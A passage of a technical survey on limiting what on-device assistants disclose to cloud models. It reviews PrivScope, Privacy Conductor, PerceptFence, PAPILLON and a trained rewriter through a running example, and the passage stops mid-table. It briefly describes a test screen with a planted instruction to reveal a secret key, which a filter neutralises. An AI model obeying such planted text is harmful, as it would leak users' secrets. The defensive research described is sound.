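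Designers often avoid the problem by treating a purpose as just a label. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) lists the lack of defined meaning for these labels among the most serious problems in the field. On Ana's phone, the controller would attach the label "find-care" to its own payload, and a governor that only compared labels would have no way to check whether the label was accurate.

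Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, use planning to define what it means to act for a purpose. They describe a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He sends a patient's record there and says it was for a diagnosis, but he also profits from the referral. Whether he acted for treatment depends on whether someone who cared only about the diagnosis would have done the same.

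To make this precise, they treat the physician as choosing a strategy, σ, which assigns an action to every state he might be in. The value of a strategy from state s is

V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) V(σ, s′)

where r is how much an action in that state serves the purpose, and t gives the probability that the action leads to each next state, s′. The sum runs over all the next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. An action is for a purpose if it belongs to a strategy that makes this value as high as possible and contains no redundant actions. An action is redundant if the physician could leave it out, change nothing else, and serve the purpose equally well. If the X-ray already shows what is wrong, for example, sending it to the private practice is redundant.

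This test is weaker than necessity and suits Ana's search better, because her home neighbourhood and the area around her office can each replace the other, so neither is necessary. Once the phone has chosen one, sending it is not redundant, but her member number is redundant whatever else the phone sends. Tschantz and colleagues also surveyed people about the word "purpose" and found that the planning account matched their answers much better than an older account, under which an action is for a purpose if it improves the result.

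The account is less helpful when information improves a result only slightly. A second opinion counts as part of making a diagnosis if it improves the diagnosis. Likewise, Ana's medical history and income are not redundant if they improve the list of dentists a little. The formula measures how well an action serves the purpose and includes no penalty for disclosure. A designer could subtract a penalty for each unit of information disclosed, but would then have to decide how large the penalty for her medical history should be. Tschantz and colleagues set out to define when an action is for a purpose, and their definition doesn't settle whether the purpose justifies the disclosure.

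Applying the definition also requires a model of the task's states, actions and rewards. An auditor who sees only what the physician did must work out which plans could have led to those actions. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz and colleagues extend the account to the use of information by modeling a planner that can't observe the whole state. For open-ended requests, somebody would have to build such a model for each new kind of task.

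DeYoung and colleagues suggest a simpler way to establish a disclosure's purpose: restrict what each part of the system can do. If a hospital's information desk can open only the patient directory and answer only directory enquiries, every disclosure it makes is for directory purposes. They estimate that, with measures like this and standard message formats, 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses and 8 of GLBA's 15 would not require a person to check individual disclosures. On a phone, the same approach would suit a module that handles only medical bookings.

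### A gate that ignores the request

Many recent assistants based on contextual integrity have a language model fill in the parameters and judge each flow. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model out of that decision. It is for organisations such as clinics, where staff use an assistant to search internal documents. A *policy authority*, which may be a person, a group or a regulation, decides who may see what. Each document has a label listing its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. A simple program, called the gate, sits between the assistant and the documents.

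The gate first checks that the person asking has an active role and that the role is valid in the current setting. It then checks that the document's label lists that role. For documents about an individual, the person asking must also be assigned to that individual, so a doctor can't open the chart of a patient they aren't assigned to. If any check fails, the gate withholds the document from the assistant, so the assistant can't reveal its contents.

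Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on 105 synthetic clinic documents and 24 users, which gives 2,520 possible flows. The gate permitted 259 and blocked 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This result shows that they built the gate correctly, but it provides little evidence about whether the policy was good.

Their more informative experiment used a language model instead of a human to write the labels. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them in two configurations. The models assigned the right sensitivity level to 78 to 86 percent of documents, but reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23 to 80 percent. Depending on the model, the gate then released 9 to 64 flows that the policy forbids and blocked 26 to 100 of the 259 that it permits.

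Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the correct labels came from a single annotator. But the models were also inconsistent. When Thornton and colleagues had each model label the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. A majority vote over the five runs did not reliably help, and for one model it released more forbidden flows than any single run. Larger models were not consistently better. Both companies now have stronger models, which may label more consistently. However, a chart doesn't contain the clinic's decision about which staff may read it, so even a model that read charts perfectly would have to get that decision from somewhere else.

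In a separate test without the gate, the models judged 214 disclosures from HIPAA court cases. The most accurate model agreed with the courts on 87.8 percent of them, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the descriptive labels and an accountable person could approve the list of recipients, but they have not yet tested this.

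On Ana's phone, the gate would make disclosure more predictable. It doesn't use the wording of the request, so a controller can't obtain more information by wording a subtask broadly. But a governor needs that wording to judge what the task requires. Without it, the gate would treat a peanut allergy the same way in a request for hiking snacks as in a request for a file-renaming script, as long as the recipient's role was the same. The gate also labels whole documents, so if Ana's calendar were one document, it would have to send both her free times and her mother's chemotherapy appointments or withhold both. A clinic can pay someone to approve labels, but Ana is unlikely to go through years of messages and mark who may receive each one.

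### Screening by content category

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) reduces the labelling work by using fewer distinctions. Its filter removes sensitive content from a user's shared screen before the assistant's model receives it. The design replaces the actors and transmission principles of contextual integrity with a flat list of content categories, and a session's policy either permits or blocks each one. In the paper's example, a screen shows a support ticket number, a secret key and a planted instruction to reveal the key. The filter keeps the ticket number and replaces the key and the instruction with placeholders. The design has separate controls for what the assistant may see, remember and say, so a user could let it use an email address to find a ticket but not repeat the address in its reply.

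Categories make the filter's behaviour easy to predict, but they have the same problem as redaction. If the filter permits "health", it passes both Ana's tooth pain and her mother's chemotherapy, and if it blocks "health", it passes neither.

Negi and Beshane tested the filter on 480 synthetic screens of the kind software developers share when they need support. It neutralised 92 percent of the secrets and personal details that text recognition could still read, compared with 58 percent for Presidio and 18 percent for gitleaks, a tool that scans for leaked passwords and keys. On types of screen they held back while writing the rules, the filter neutralised 97 percent but kept only 76 percent of the text that mattered for the task.

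The filter's coverage was also narrow. In a separate test with disguised data, it neutralised 83 percent of the personal numbers that both it and Presidio were built to catch, compared with Presidio's 18 percent. It neutralised only 15 percent of the remaining cases, compared with Presidio's 24 percent. The prototype also doesn't categorise information. Negi and Beshane supplied a label for each test scenario, and the program looked up the matching action. A phone would have to produce these labels itself, for example by recognising that "Mum chemo Thurs" is health information about someone other than the phone's owner.

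## PrivScope: a filter built on task-scoped disclosure

PrivScope, which Seeam and colleagues described in May 2026, produces its own labels on the device, so nobody has to mark up documents beforehand. It splits a draft payload into units, records where each one came from, and uses the device's language model to determine which units the cloud model needs. It handles one kind of delegation, a search in which the cloud model returns a list of options, such as dentists, and the device picks one.

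### Splitting the payload into units

Seeam and colleagues define a payload as over-disclosing if it includes something the subtask doesn't need in any form, or gives something the subtask does need in too much detail. PrivScope first finds the units of information in the payload, then looks for unnecessary units, and then for unnecessary detail. It finds the units in three passes. It searches the payload for exact values from the user's stored profile. It then applies fixed patterns that catch email addresses, phone numbers, dates and times. Finally, spaCy, an open-source language parser, picks out less regular content such as symptoms, providers' names and preferences. The profile search comes first because it can find values like Ana's insurance member number, which the phone has on file but a parser would often miss because insurers use no common format.

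Contact details, identifiers, payment details and passwords go straight into a *binding table* that never leaves the phone. A search for dentists doesn't need them, though a booking will. Every other value becomes a unit with four fields:

u = ⟨id, v, T, src⟩

Here id is a local identifier, v the value and T its type, such as location or symptom. The last field, src, gives the unit's *provenance* as one of three labels. "Request" means the user's current request contains the value. "Working_state" means the value matches something in the profile or the history of earlier tasks. "Unknown" means the controller wrote or reworded the value and PrivScope can't trace it to the request or the working state.

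Ana's member number therefore goes into the binding table, and her other six pieces of information become units. Her tooth pain has the source "request". The other five count as working state. Her address and insurer come from her profile, her free times and the note about her mother come from a calendar lookup, and her former dentist's name comes from an earlier task.

PrivScope later uses the leftover words as a scaffold for the outgoing message. As Seeam and colleagues describe the algorithm, anything the extractor fails to recognise would stay in that scaffold and leave the phone without any decision about it. A small parser can miss text like "Mum chemo Thurs". Seeam and colleagues list implicit and domain-specific content as future work.

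### One judgement and two guards

PrivScope gives all the units to the local model in a single call. For each unit, the model returns a role, "cloud" or "local", and a confidence score. A unit should get the role "cloud" if leaving it out would make the search less useful. PrivScope treats malformed or low-confidence answers as "local", so it withholds units by default.

The confidence check is a weak safeguard. Seeam and colleagues support it by citing *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024), which found that models were more often right when they kept an answer after being asked to reconsider. But PrivScope uses the model's self-reported confidence score, and Pawitan and Holmes found a strong tendency to overstate that score. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports the same tendency in all five models it tested,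 on 10,000 reasoning problems. A local model that wrongly judges the chemotherapy note necessary for the search may therefore still report high confidence.

Two fixed rules can then override the model. The first keeps any unit of unknown origin from going to the cloud. The second allows a unit from the working state to go only if the current request explicitly depends on it, as when the user asks to avoid a provider she saw before or to reuse details from an earlier booking. Being on the same topic as the request isn't enough. Neither rule applies to units from the request itself, because Seeam and colleagues think the user's authorization is strongest for what she has just typed.

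The rules matter because the same local model drafts the payload and then judges it. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of tests for assistants' memory, argues that an agent is badly placed to govern information it is trying to use, because it will take whatever helps with the task. PrivScope's binding table and ban on untraceable units don't depend on the local model's assessment of what is useful.

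For Ana, the guard on stored material withholds the former dentist and her mother's chemotherapy even if the local model marks them "cloud", because nothing in her request depends on them. Her address is a harder case. She asked for a dentist without mentioning a place, so a strict reading of the rule would withhold her location too and ruin the search. Seeam and colleagues can't intend that, since they keep locations and insurers as possible search terms and their own dental example sends a coarse location. Whether Ana's location is sent depends on how broadly the program applies "explicitly depends".

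If Ana asks for "a dentist near home who takes my insurance", the difficulty goes away because her request now depends on both stored facts. Many of the test requests probably avoided the problem this way, since the list of phrases used to build them includes "near home" and "takes insurance". Shorter requests that leave out such details would be a harder test of the guard.

### How much detail to send

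PrivScope then chooses a level of detail for each unit marked "cloud". For each type of information, it uses a list of representations ordered from general to specific, which Seeam and colleagues call an abstraction hierarchy. For a location, the levels are region, city, neighbourhood and exact address. For a date, they are month, week, range of days and exact date. Symptoms and preferences have no standard hierarchy, so the local model creates one as needed. For Ana's tooth pain, the levels might be "health concern", "dental concern" and "tooth pain".

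Some values have no useful vaguer form. "An insurance company" wouldn't help anyone find a dentist who accepts Ana's insurance, so this value's ladder has only one rung, and the filter sends the insurer's name in full.

If each ladder's coarsest rung is level 0 and kᵢ is the level chosen for unit i, the ideal choice is

k* = arg min Σ kᵢ  subject to  Succ(P̂(k)) = 1

P̂(k) is the payload written at those levels, and Succ equals 1 if the device can turn the cloud model's response into a usable result. In words, the total detail should be as low as possible while the search still works.

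A phone can't solve this when Ana makes her request, because whether "region" is specific enough depends on how the cloud model responds, and the phone must send a payload to find out. Trying one version after another would send the provider several payloads, when the goal is to disclose as little as possible. However, Seeam and colleagues argue that such stepwise refinement would reveal almost nothing beyond the final version.

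A calibration program tests levels of detail beforehand on representative tasks. For each combination of task type and unit type, it starts at the coarsest level and adds detail until the response is usable. If the results are spread over too wide an area, it refines the location, and if they don't fit the available times, it refines the times. The phone later looks up the stored level and sends a single payload, so whoever runs the calibration decides how precisely Ana's phone describes her.

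The formula also has some odd results. It adds up rungs from different ladders, so going from city to neighbourhood adds as much to the total as going from "dental concern" to "tooth pain", even if Ana considers one more sensitive than the other. The insurer's name adds nothing, because it is at level 0 of its one-rung ladder.

Calibration also leaves out the cloud model, even though the details a task needs depend heavily on which model does it. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, ran the kind of search that a phone can't. They took messages full of personal details, began with the most heavily censored version of each, and restored details until a model's answer was as good as its answer to the original. With GPT-5 answering open-ended messages, they could delete 85.7 percent of the details and had to keep only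 5.7 percent unchanged. With a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, they had to keep 69.7 percent unchanged. Levels calibrated on a weak cloud model would therefore send a stronger one more than it needs.

Zhou and colleagues put the deleted details back into the answer before judging it, so deletion hurt the answer less than it would in Ana's case. Restoring details works for a name in a letter but not for the location in a search. They also asked models to predict the minimum disclosure without running the search for it. The models mostly disclosed more than that search had shown to be necessary, and they tended to make details vaguer when they could have deleted them. PrivScope's local model makes a similar prediction each time it assigns roles.

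This is how Ana's draft would probably come out if she asked for a dentist near home who takes her insurance:

| Unit | Recorded source | Role | What the cloud model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth pain | Request | Cloud | "Dental concern" |
| Home address | Working state | Cloud, because she said "near home" | Her city or neighbourhood |
| Insurer's name | Working state | Cloud, because she mentioned her insurance | The name in full |
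| Member number | Profile | Binding table | Nothing |
| Free times | Working state | Local | Nothing |
| Mother's chemotherapy | Working state | Local | Nothing |
| Former dentist's name | Working state | Local | Nothing |

Most people would be happy with that result. But "dental concern" sounds less urgent than "tooth pain", so the list may leave out dentists who see emergencies. Calibration would reveal this problem only if some of its practice tasks were urgent.

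### Choosing on the device

When the list of dentists comes back, the phone ranks them by distance from Ana's exact address, checks them against the details of her insurance plan, and drops those who can't see her when she is free. It can also drop her former dentist. Ana loses little by withholding these facts, because the phone still uses them after the search.

If she chooses a practice, the phone fills in the booking form from the binding table, a disclosure that PrivScope doesn't govern. The outcome then becomes part of the working state, where the same guards apply to it in later tasks.

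The division of labour works only if the search can be separated from the choice. It would help little if Ana wanted to know whether two of her mother's medicines interact, because that question consists of the private details. Seeam and colleagues also exclude tasks in which the cloud model must look something up by an exact identifier, such as an insurance claim number.

### One hundred medical bookings

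Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 synthetic requests for medical appointments. They sampled 50 combinations of a service, some constraints and some sensitive facts, and had GPT-4o-mini turn each into two requests. In one request, the user wants a diagnostic visit because of eczema and a possible sexually transmitted disease, works nights, and takes the bus after six. GPT-4o-mini had to copy every sensitive fact word for word, so these requests contain far more private detail than a simple request such as "find me a dentist".

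The main test ran on a laptop, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the local model. The cloud models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Seeam and colleagues compared PrivScope with sending the draft payload unchanged, redacting it with Microsoft's *Presidio*, and prompting the local model to rewrite it with privacy in mind. Presidio finds personal information using a trained name recognizer along with fixed patterns, rules and checksums, and Microsoft cautions that it may not find everything.

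| | No filter | PrivScope | Presidio | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any leak | 96% | 88% | 94% | 97% |
| Sensitive facts revealed, average per task | 81.2% | 56.0% | 58.2% | 63.2% |
| Tasks revealing any stored fact | 100% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Stored facts revealed, average per task | 9.5% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Private values an attacker recovered | 64.3% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 39.6% |
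| Task success, GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 82% | 73% | 86% |
| Task success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 84% | 63% | 85% |
| Task success, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 17% | 1% | 6% |
| Candidate recall, GPT-4o-mini | – | 54.1% | 25.5% | 49.9% |
| Candidate recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 69.6% | 7.5% | 58.8% |
| Candidate recall, Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 24.7% | 21.3% | 16.9% |
| Added delay | – | 3.13 s | 0.04 s | 2.03 s |

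PrivScope also reduced profile leakage, the share of facts from the user's profile that reached the cloud, from 17.7 percent to zero. This is its most striking result, but it is little evidence for task-scoped disclosure, because Seeam and colleagues credit it to the binding table, which holds back names, phone numbers and member numbers whatever the subtask is. The table in effect redacts by category, using a perfect list of the user's details.

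A task succeeds if at least two of three judge models find the response usable. PrivScope lost five tasks out of 100 on each of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Claude Haiku's low scores have little to do with filtering, since it mostly gave general advice instead of naming providers even without a filter. Candidate recall is the share of providers returned without a filter that still appear with one. PrivScope had the highest recall on all three models, but with GPT-4o-mini it still lost nearly half of the original list. Some of the replacements may have been just as good, and a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

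Rewriting by the local model kept task success slightly higher than PrivScope did, but it hid less. It was a weak baseline because its prompt included instructions to keep details that might help and to "be mindful of sensitive information when not required", but nothing about replacing an exact detail with a vaguer one. A better prompt might close part of the gap. PrivScope's advantage over Presidio is more convincing, because Presidio often removed the locations that the search needed and still revealed more stored facts.

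Almost all of the delay came from the two stages that use the local model, and judging what was needed took about 70 percent of the delay. Four other local models, with up to 8 billion parameters, took between 3.8 and 9.7 seconds. Phi-3 was the slowest despite being one of the smallest, because it produced wordy drafts with more units to judge. These times are for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a phone could well be slower.

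Across all five local models, the attacker's recovery rate under PrivScope stayed between 19.4 and 23.8 percent. The share of tasks with any leak ranged from 50 to 97 percent, so the choice of local model affected that measure more than the filter did. Small differences in these figures don't mean much. When Llama 3.2 did the rewriting, the recovery rate was 39.6 percent in the main test, but in the five-model comparison it was at least 43.4 percent for every model, including Llama 3.2.

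### Zero profile leakage and 92 percent of tasks

No profile fact leaked, but 92 percent of tasks still revealed a stored fact. Those facts must have come from the history of earlier tasks, since stored facts include that history as well as the profile.

Most of these facts were probably ones the user had typed again, so they don't necessarily show that the guards failed. Seeam and colleagues separately measured stored facts that the controller added when the request didn't mention them. On average, 0.3 percent of stored facts reached the cloud this way, compared with 3.3 percent overall. If the two averages have the same base, about nine in ten of the stored facts revealed were also in the user's request. For example, if Ana had told her phone about her toothache last week and mentioned it again today, sending "tooth pain" would count as revealing a stored fact, but the guard on stored material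 wouldn't apply because she had just typed it.

The 92 percent also includes any task that revealed even one fact. If 92 percent of tasks revealed something but the average share of facts revealed was only 3.3 percent, the stores must typically have held about 28 facts or more, with one or two revealed each time.

The table also lists 92 percent of tasks as revealing a stored sensitive fact but only 88 percent as having a leak of any kind, although every task in the first group should also be in the second. The unfiltered payloads show the same mismatch, with 100 and 96 percent. The two measures must count different sets of facts, so neither is a subset of the other.

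### What the measurements leave out

None of the leak measures directly tests the formal definition of over-disclosure. Over-disclosure depends on what the subtask needs, but a leak is any marked sensitive fact that reaches the cloud, even one the subtask needs. For example, a user who wants a test for a sexually transmitted disease has to say so, which counts as a leak. The 88 percent figure therefore includes both over-disclosure and facts that the searches required, and it could not have reached zero without ruining many of the searches.

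The opposite problem is that the leak measures don't count vaguer versions of a detail. If PrivScope changes "eczema" to "skin condition", they count no leak, even when the search didn't need the skin condition at all. The attacker test partly makes up for this. Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini took turns trying to recover the private values from a filtered payload, while the other scored the guesses, with half marks for partial recovery. Making a detail vaguer protects it better than leaving it unchanged, but in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, attackers still recovered 5.6 to 14.9 percent of the details made vaguer, compared with 2.7 to 7.7 percent of deleted ones.

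Medical booking is also a convenient domain for this design because the searches resemble each other, the designers could list the relevant unit types in advance, and one set of calibrated levels could serve for every search. *PlanTwin* tested its filter on 60 tasks in ten domains, and with three of four cloud models, plan quality stayed within about 4 percent of the unprotected result. But that filter gives the cloud model an abstract description of the local files and tools to plan with, so the result doesn't show that PrivScope's ladders would work for landlords' letters or tax returns.

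Goel and colleagues provide some evidence, from settings other than booking, on the effects of restricting the use of stored facts. In their tests of memory systems, rules about what a system may recall could reduce inappropriate disclosure, but they also made the assistant less helpful.

All the models in PrivScope's tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are considerably stronger. A better local model should judge more accurately which details a task needs, and a better cloud model can probably do the search with less information. But stronger models could also weaken the filter's protection, because a provider that wanted to reconstruct the details it had blurred would use its best model, and the attackers in the tests were small, cheap ones.

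### PrivScope and the five parameters

Seeam and colleagues present PrivScope as a way to limit disclosure and cite Nissenbaum's 2004 article only to support particular controls. Her theory of contextual integrity can still fairly be used to judge how much of a privacy norm the design can express.

PrivScope represents only one of the five parameters in full, the information type, which each unit carries as T. But even its types are engineering categories. "Date" and "location" are useful for building ladders, while Nissenbaum takes her types from social life, where a date might mark a court hearing or the start of a pregnancy.

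In PrivScope, the sender is always the user's own controller, and the recipient is always a provider that does its job honestly and can read everything it receives. For a search, this is a reasonable simplification of the kind Nissenbaum allows, but it means PrivScope would send the same payload to a company that trains on it as to a server that deletes it unread.

The transmission principle is also constant. Information passes if the search needs it, in the least specific form that works. No unit can have its own condition, such as "in confidence" or "only with her consent".

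A unit in PrivScope has fields for its value, type and source, but none for its subject, the person it is about. A match with the profile implies that a value concerns the user, but otherwise the program cannot tell Ana's symptoms from her mother's. The published example requests are about the user's own health, so this omission was unlikely to cause errors in the tests.

The social context doesn't appear either, except as a task type that selects the calibrated levels. The procedure in Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*, a guide to applying the theory, starts with the social setting because the setting gives the five parameters their meaning.

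### Provenance as a stand-in for context

PrivScope uses provenance in place of context, which is a sensible but limited substitute. A fact left over from an earlier task has often moved from one social setting into another, which is what worries Nissenbaum most. Requiring a reason before the fact is shared again puts the burden of justification on disclosure, as she would. Provenance is also easy to record.

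But tasks and contexts have different boundaries. Ana's last dental appointment and her present search both belong to health care, and she might expect a receptionist to ask about that appointment when arranging the next one. PrivScope applies the same scrutiny to that history as to a note about her mother. A single request can also combine facts from friendship, work and medicine, and PrivScope labels them all "request".

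If Ana types Daniel's diagnosis when she asks for walking routes, the diagnosis comes from the request and faces only the test of need, which it passes. Her insurer's name comes from the working state and faces the stricter guard. PrivScope therefore protects her insurer's name more strictly than a diagnosis that a friend asked her to keep secret.

The label "unknown" has a different weakness, which is that it depends on wording. If the controller changes "tooth pain" to "dental discomfort" and PrivScope can't trace the phrase, the phone withholds harmless information the search needs. This errs on the side of privacy, and a controller that quotes the user exactly would avoid the problem.

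Richer labels are possible. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes that an assistant store each fact together with its audience, the people who were present when it recorded the fact. The assistant may use the fact in a later conversation only if everyone now present belonged to that audience:

V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

V(C) is the set of people in the current conversation, and Aud(F) is the audience of fact F. Under the rule, something Daniel told Ana privately could come up again between the two of them but not in a group chat. The rule let no forbidden fact through in 79 synthetic scenarios, but Liu points out that its construction guarantees this result.

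The rule can't be applied unchanged between phone and cloud. If the cloud provider counted as a member of the conversation, the rule would block nearly everything, because the provider was hardly ever present when Ana's phone received information. The label would still be useful. If the diagnosis were labeled "Ana and Daniel only", a governor would have a reason to ask Ana before sending it. But many facts would lack such a label, since a calendar entry has no audience except its owner, and Ana's mother may have told her about the chemotherapy in person.

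Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, address a different gap by making permissions depend on the recipient. Their system, GAAP, asks the user whether a particular item may go to a particular outside party, including the AI provider, and stores the answer. Ana could let a dental practice have her member number and refuse it to everyone else. But GAAP's permissions don't depend on the task, so once Ana had allowed the AI provider to see her insurer's name for a dental search, GAAP would also allow it in a request about holiday reading. PrivScope would withhold it there because the task doesn't need it.

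Neither system identifies whose information it is handling, and both treat what the user types as hers to send. Stanley and colleagues treat the whole prompt as public and expect users to keep private values out of it, by writing "given my age" instead of the age itself. That might work for a birthday or a card number, but Ana would probably struggle to ask about Daniel's walking holiday without mentioning what makes walking difficult for him.

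## Training a small model to withhold what a task does not need

PrivScope surrounds a general-purpose small model with fixed rules. Another approach is to train the small model to rewrite each request so that it contains only what the cloud model needs. Huang and colleagues did this in June 2026, building on two earlier systems that relied on instructions alone.

### PAPILLON and the rewritten question

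*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) named the problem *privacy-conscious delegation*. The device should answer the user as well as it can with the cloud model's help, while revealing as little private information to that model as possible.

PAPILLON calls the local model twice, first to write a new prompt for the cloud model, and then to combine the cloud model's reply with the user's original query into the final answer. For a job application, the cloud model can draft a general letter, and the device can add the names of the applicant and the employer.

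Li and colleagues tested this on real queries that people had sent to ChatGPT about job applications, company finances and emails they had received. They collected 901 queries and set aside 237 for the test. They used a program to search for better wording of the local model's two instructions, without retraining the model. With Llama 3.1 8B on the device and GPT-4o-mini in the cloud, the search raised the share of answers at least as good as ChatGPT's originals from 71.8 to 85.5 percent. The share of private details that reached the cloud fell from 17.4 to 7.5 percent.

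GPT-4o-mini scored 88.2 percent on unchanged queries and 77.2 percent on redacted ones. Llama scored 81.5 percent on its own, without sending anything. The cloud model therefore added only 6.7 points when the queries were unchanged, and it did worse than Llama alone when they were redacted. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) suggests that the local model could be more selective about which queries it sends, which seems sensible given such a small gain.

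The method also depended on the local model's ability. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the search for better instructions improved the answers but raised leakage from 27.8 to 39.3 percent. Some rewritten prompts no longer matched the user's request. In one case the user wanted an email rewritten, but PAPILLON sent the cloud model a question about cheap transport.

PAPILLON's test counts only explicit identifiers, such as names and companies, as leaks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions are private too but harder to extract. A payload that mentioned the chemotherapy of Ana's mother without naming her could therefore count as free of leaks.

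### Sorting details by need

Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Users From Themselves*, filtered details by whether the task needs them instead of whether they are identifiers. Their local model first works out the subject area and the task. It then decides which sensitive details are essential and rewrites the message without the others. The user can accept the new version, edit it or go back to the original.

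In the main example, Jane, a single parent of two with newly diagnosed diabetes, asks for affordable treatment options. The method classifies "diabetes" as essential and her name, her family and the word "affordable" as non-essential. The rewritten message asks for diabetes treatments without mentioning cost, which keeps her finances private but changes her question.

To see how often people overshare, Ngong and colleagues had a very large Llama model examine 11,305 conversations that ChatGPT users had published. It found clear cases of unneeded sensitive details in 2,849, about a quarter. They also asked 24 people to compare 20 original prompts with rewritten ones, and 76.2 percent preferred the rewritten ones. All the percentages they report fit 21 respondents better than 24, so they may have left a few people out. They conclude that this kind of privacy is "quite subjective". They say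 their method doesn't suit tasks such as translation, where the exact content matters, and suggest placeholders for those.

### Requests written backwards from their labels

Huang and colleagues used the same division into essential and non-essential details to train a model. Each request in their benchmark, DelegateCI-Bench, comes with two lists of *spans* (stretches of text such as "allergic to peanuts"). One list contains the essential spans, and the other those that are sensitive but not essential.

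The benchmark has 3,167 requests, 2,217 general and 950 medical. Huang and colleagues generated most of the general requests synthetically, starting with the labels. A program first picks a subject area, a type of task and the person the information is about. It then draws from 30 kinds of personal attribute and labels each chosen attribute essential or non-essential. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a natural-sounding message that includes all of them. GPT-4o then reads the message without seeing the labels and sorts the details into the same two groups. The program generally keeps a request only if GPT-4o correctly sorts at least 80 percent of the details in each group, and about 85 percent of requests pass.

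The other 345 general requests are real messages to ChatGPT that GPT-4o labelled. The medical requests are exam questions. GPT-4o marked the clues that determine the answer, then added irrelevant personal details.

In the synthetic requests, simple rules determine which personal attributes can be essential. For coding, translation, summaries, multiple-choice questions and information retrieval, no personal attribute counts as essential. For personal advice, the program draws one or two essential attributes from a list for the subject area. For letters and stories, a name is always essential. If the program classed Ana's request for a dentist as information retrieval, it would mark both her location and her toothache as things to withhold.

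About 15 percent of the draws include a trap. In one kind, the same type of information appears on both lists but concerns different people, like Ana's toothache and her mother's chemotherapy. A model can't handle such a request by learning that health information is always or never needed.

### How the reward works

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model writes several versions of a request, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The score for a rewrite y is

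R(y) = −1 if y leaks any non-essential span,

R(y) = ρ^α × min(1, exp(1 − |y|/ℓ*)) otherwise.

Here ρ is the share of essential spans that the rewrite keeps, and α is an exponent between 0 and 1. The second factor penalises length, where |y| is the length of the rewrite and ℓ* is a target length from a sample rewrite that a stronger model wrote beforehand. Without this penalty, the model could pad its text with harmless material that might match more essential spans.

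The program counts a non-essential span as leaked if all its significant words appear in the rewrite, or if an automatic measure of similarity in meaning exceeds a threshold. It uses the same test to decide whether an essential span has survived. It doesn't penalise a non-essential span that shares words with an essential one. An empty rewrite scores −1.

Suppose a rewrite leaks nothing, keeps three of four essential spans and runs 20 percent over the target length. The paper gives no value for α, so take 0.5 as an illustration:

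- **Essential spans:** 0.75^0.5 = 0.866
- **Length:** exp(1 − 1.2) = 0.819
- **Reward:** 0.866 × 0.819 = 0.709

If the same rewrite also mentioned one non-essential detail, its reward would be −1.

The exponent gives the first essential spans the most weight. With α at 0.5, keeping one span out of four earns 0.5, while going from three to four adds only 0.134. Huang and colleagues chose this shape to give the model a strong signal early in training, when it keeps few spans. However, the model also loses little reward by dropping the last span, so when it is unsure whether a span would cause a leak, the reward encourages it to remove too much. Suppose a rewrite of acceptable length keeps three spans and is certain not to leak. Adding the fourth raises the reward from 0.866 to 1, but a leak would reduce it to −1. Adding the span therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the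 chance of a leak by less than about 7 percentage points. Without the exponent, the limit would be 12.5 points.

For each request, the model writes eight rewrites, and training compares each one with the rest of its group:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

Âᵢ is the advantage of rewrite i, std(R) is the spread of the eight rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes rewrites with a positive advantage more likely. A reward of 0.709 would therefore make a rewrite more likely if most of the others leaked, but less likely if the others averaged 0.8.

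Huang and colleagues retrained the model without each part of the reward in turn to check that both mattered. Without the penalty for leaks, the model learned to copy its input, and the share of rewrites with a leak rose six- to eightfold. Without the reward for essential spans, it learned to write almost nothing, and the share of essential spans it kept fell by roughly half on general requests and from 71.0 to 29.9 percent on medical ones.

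### Results on general and medical requests

Huang and colleagues tested the trained rewriter on 1,600 requests it had not seen in training, with GPT-4o as the cloud model. As in PAPILLON, a local model combined GPT-4o's reply with the original request to write the final answer. The table gives the results, in percent, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model. An answer to a general request counts as useful if a judge model rates it at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the unfiltered request. For medical requests, the measure is the share of exam questions answered correctly.

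| | No cloud | Presidio | PAPILLON | Ngong and colleagues | Trained rewriter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: requests with a leak | – | 89.6 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 8.0 | – |
| General: essential spans kept | – | 96.2 | 52.4 | 40.6 | 59.8 | – |
| General: useful answers | 87.2 | 89.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 100 |
| Medical: requests with a leak | – | 1.8 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 4.2 | – |
| Medical: essential spans kept | – | 95.3 | 61.7 | 41.9 | 71.0 | – |
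| Medical: correct answers | 60.7 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 79.5 |

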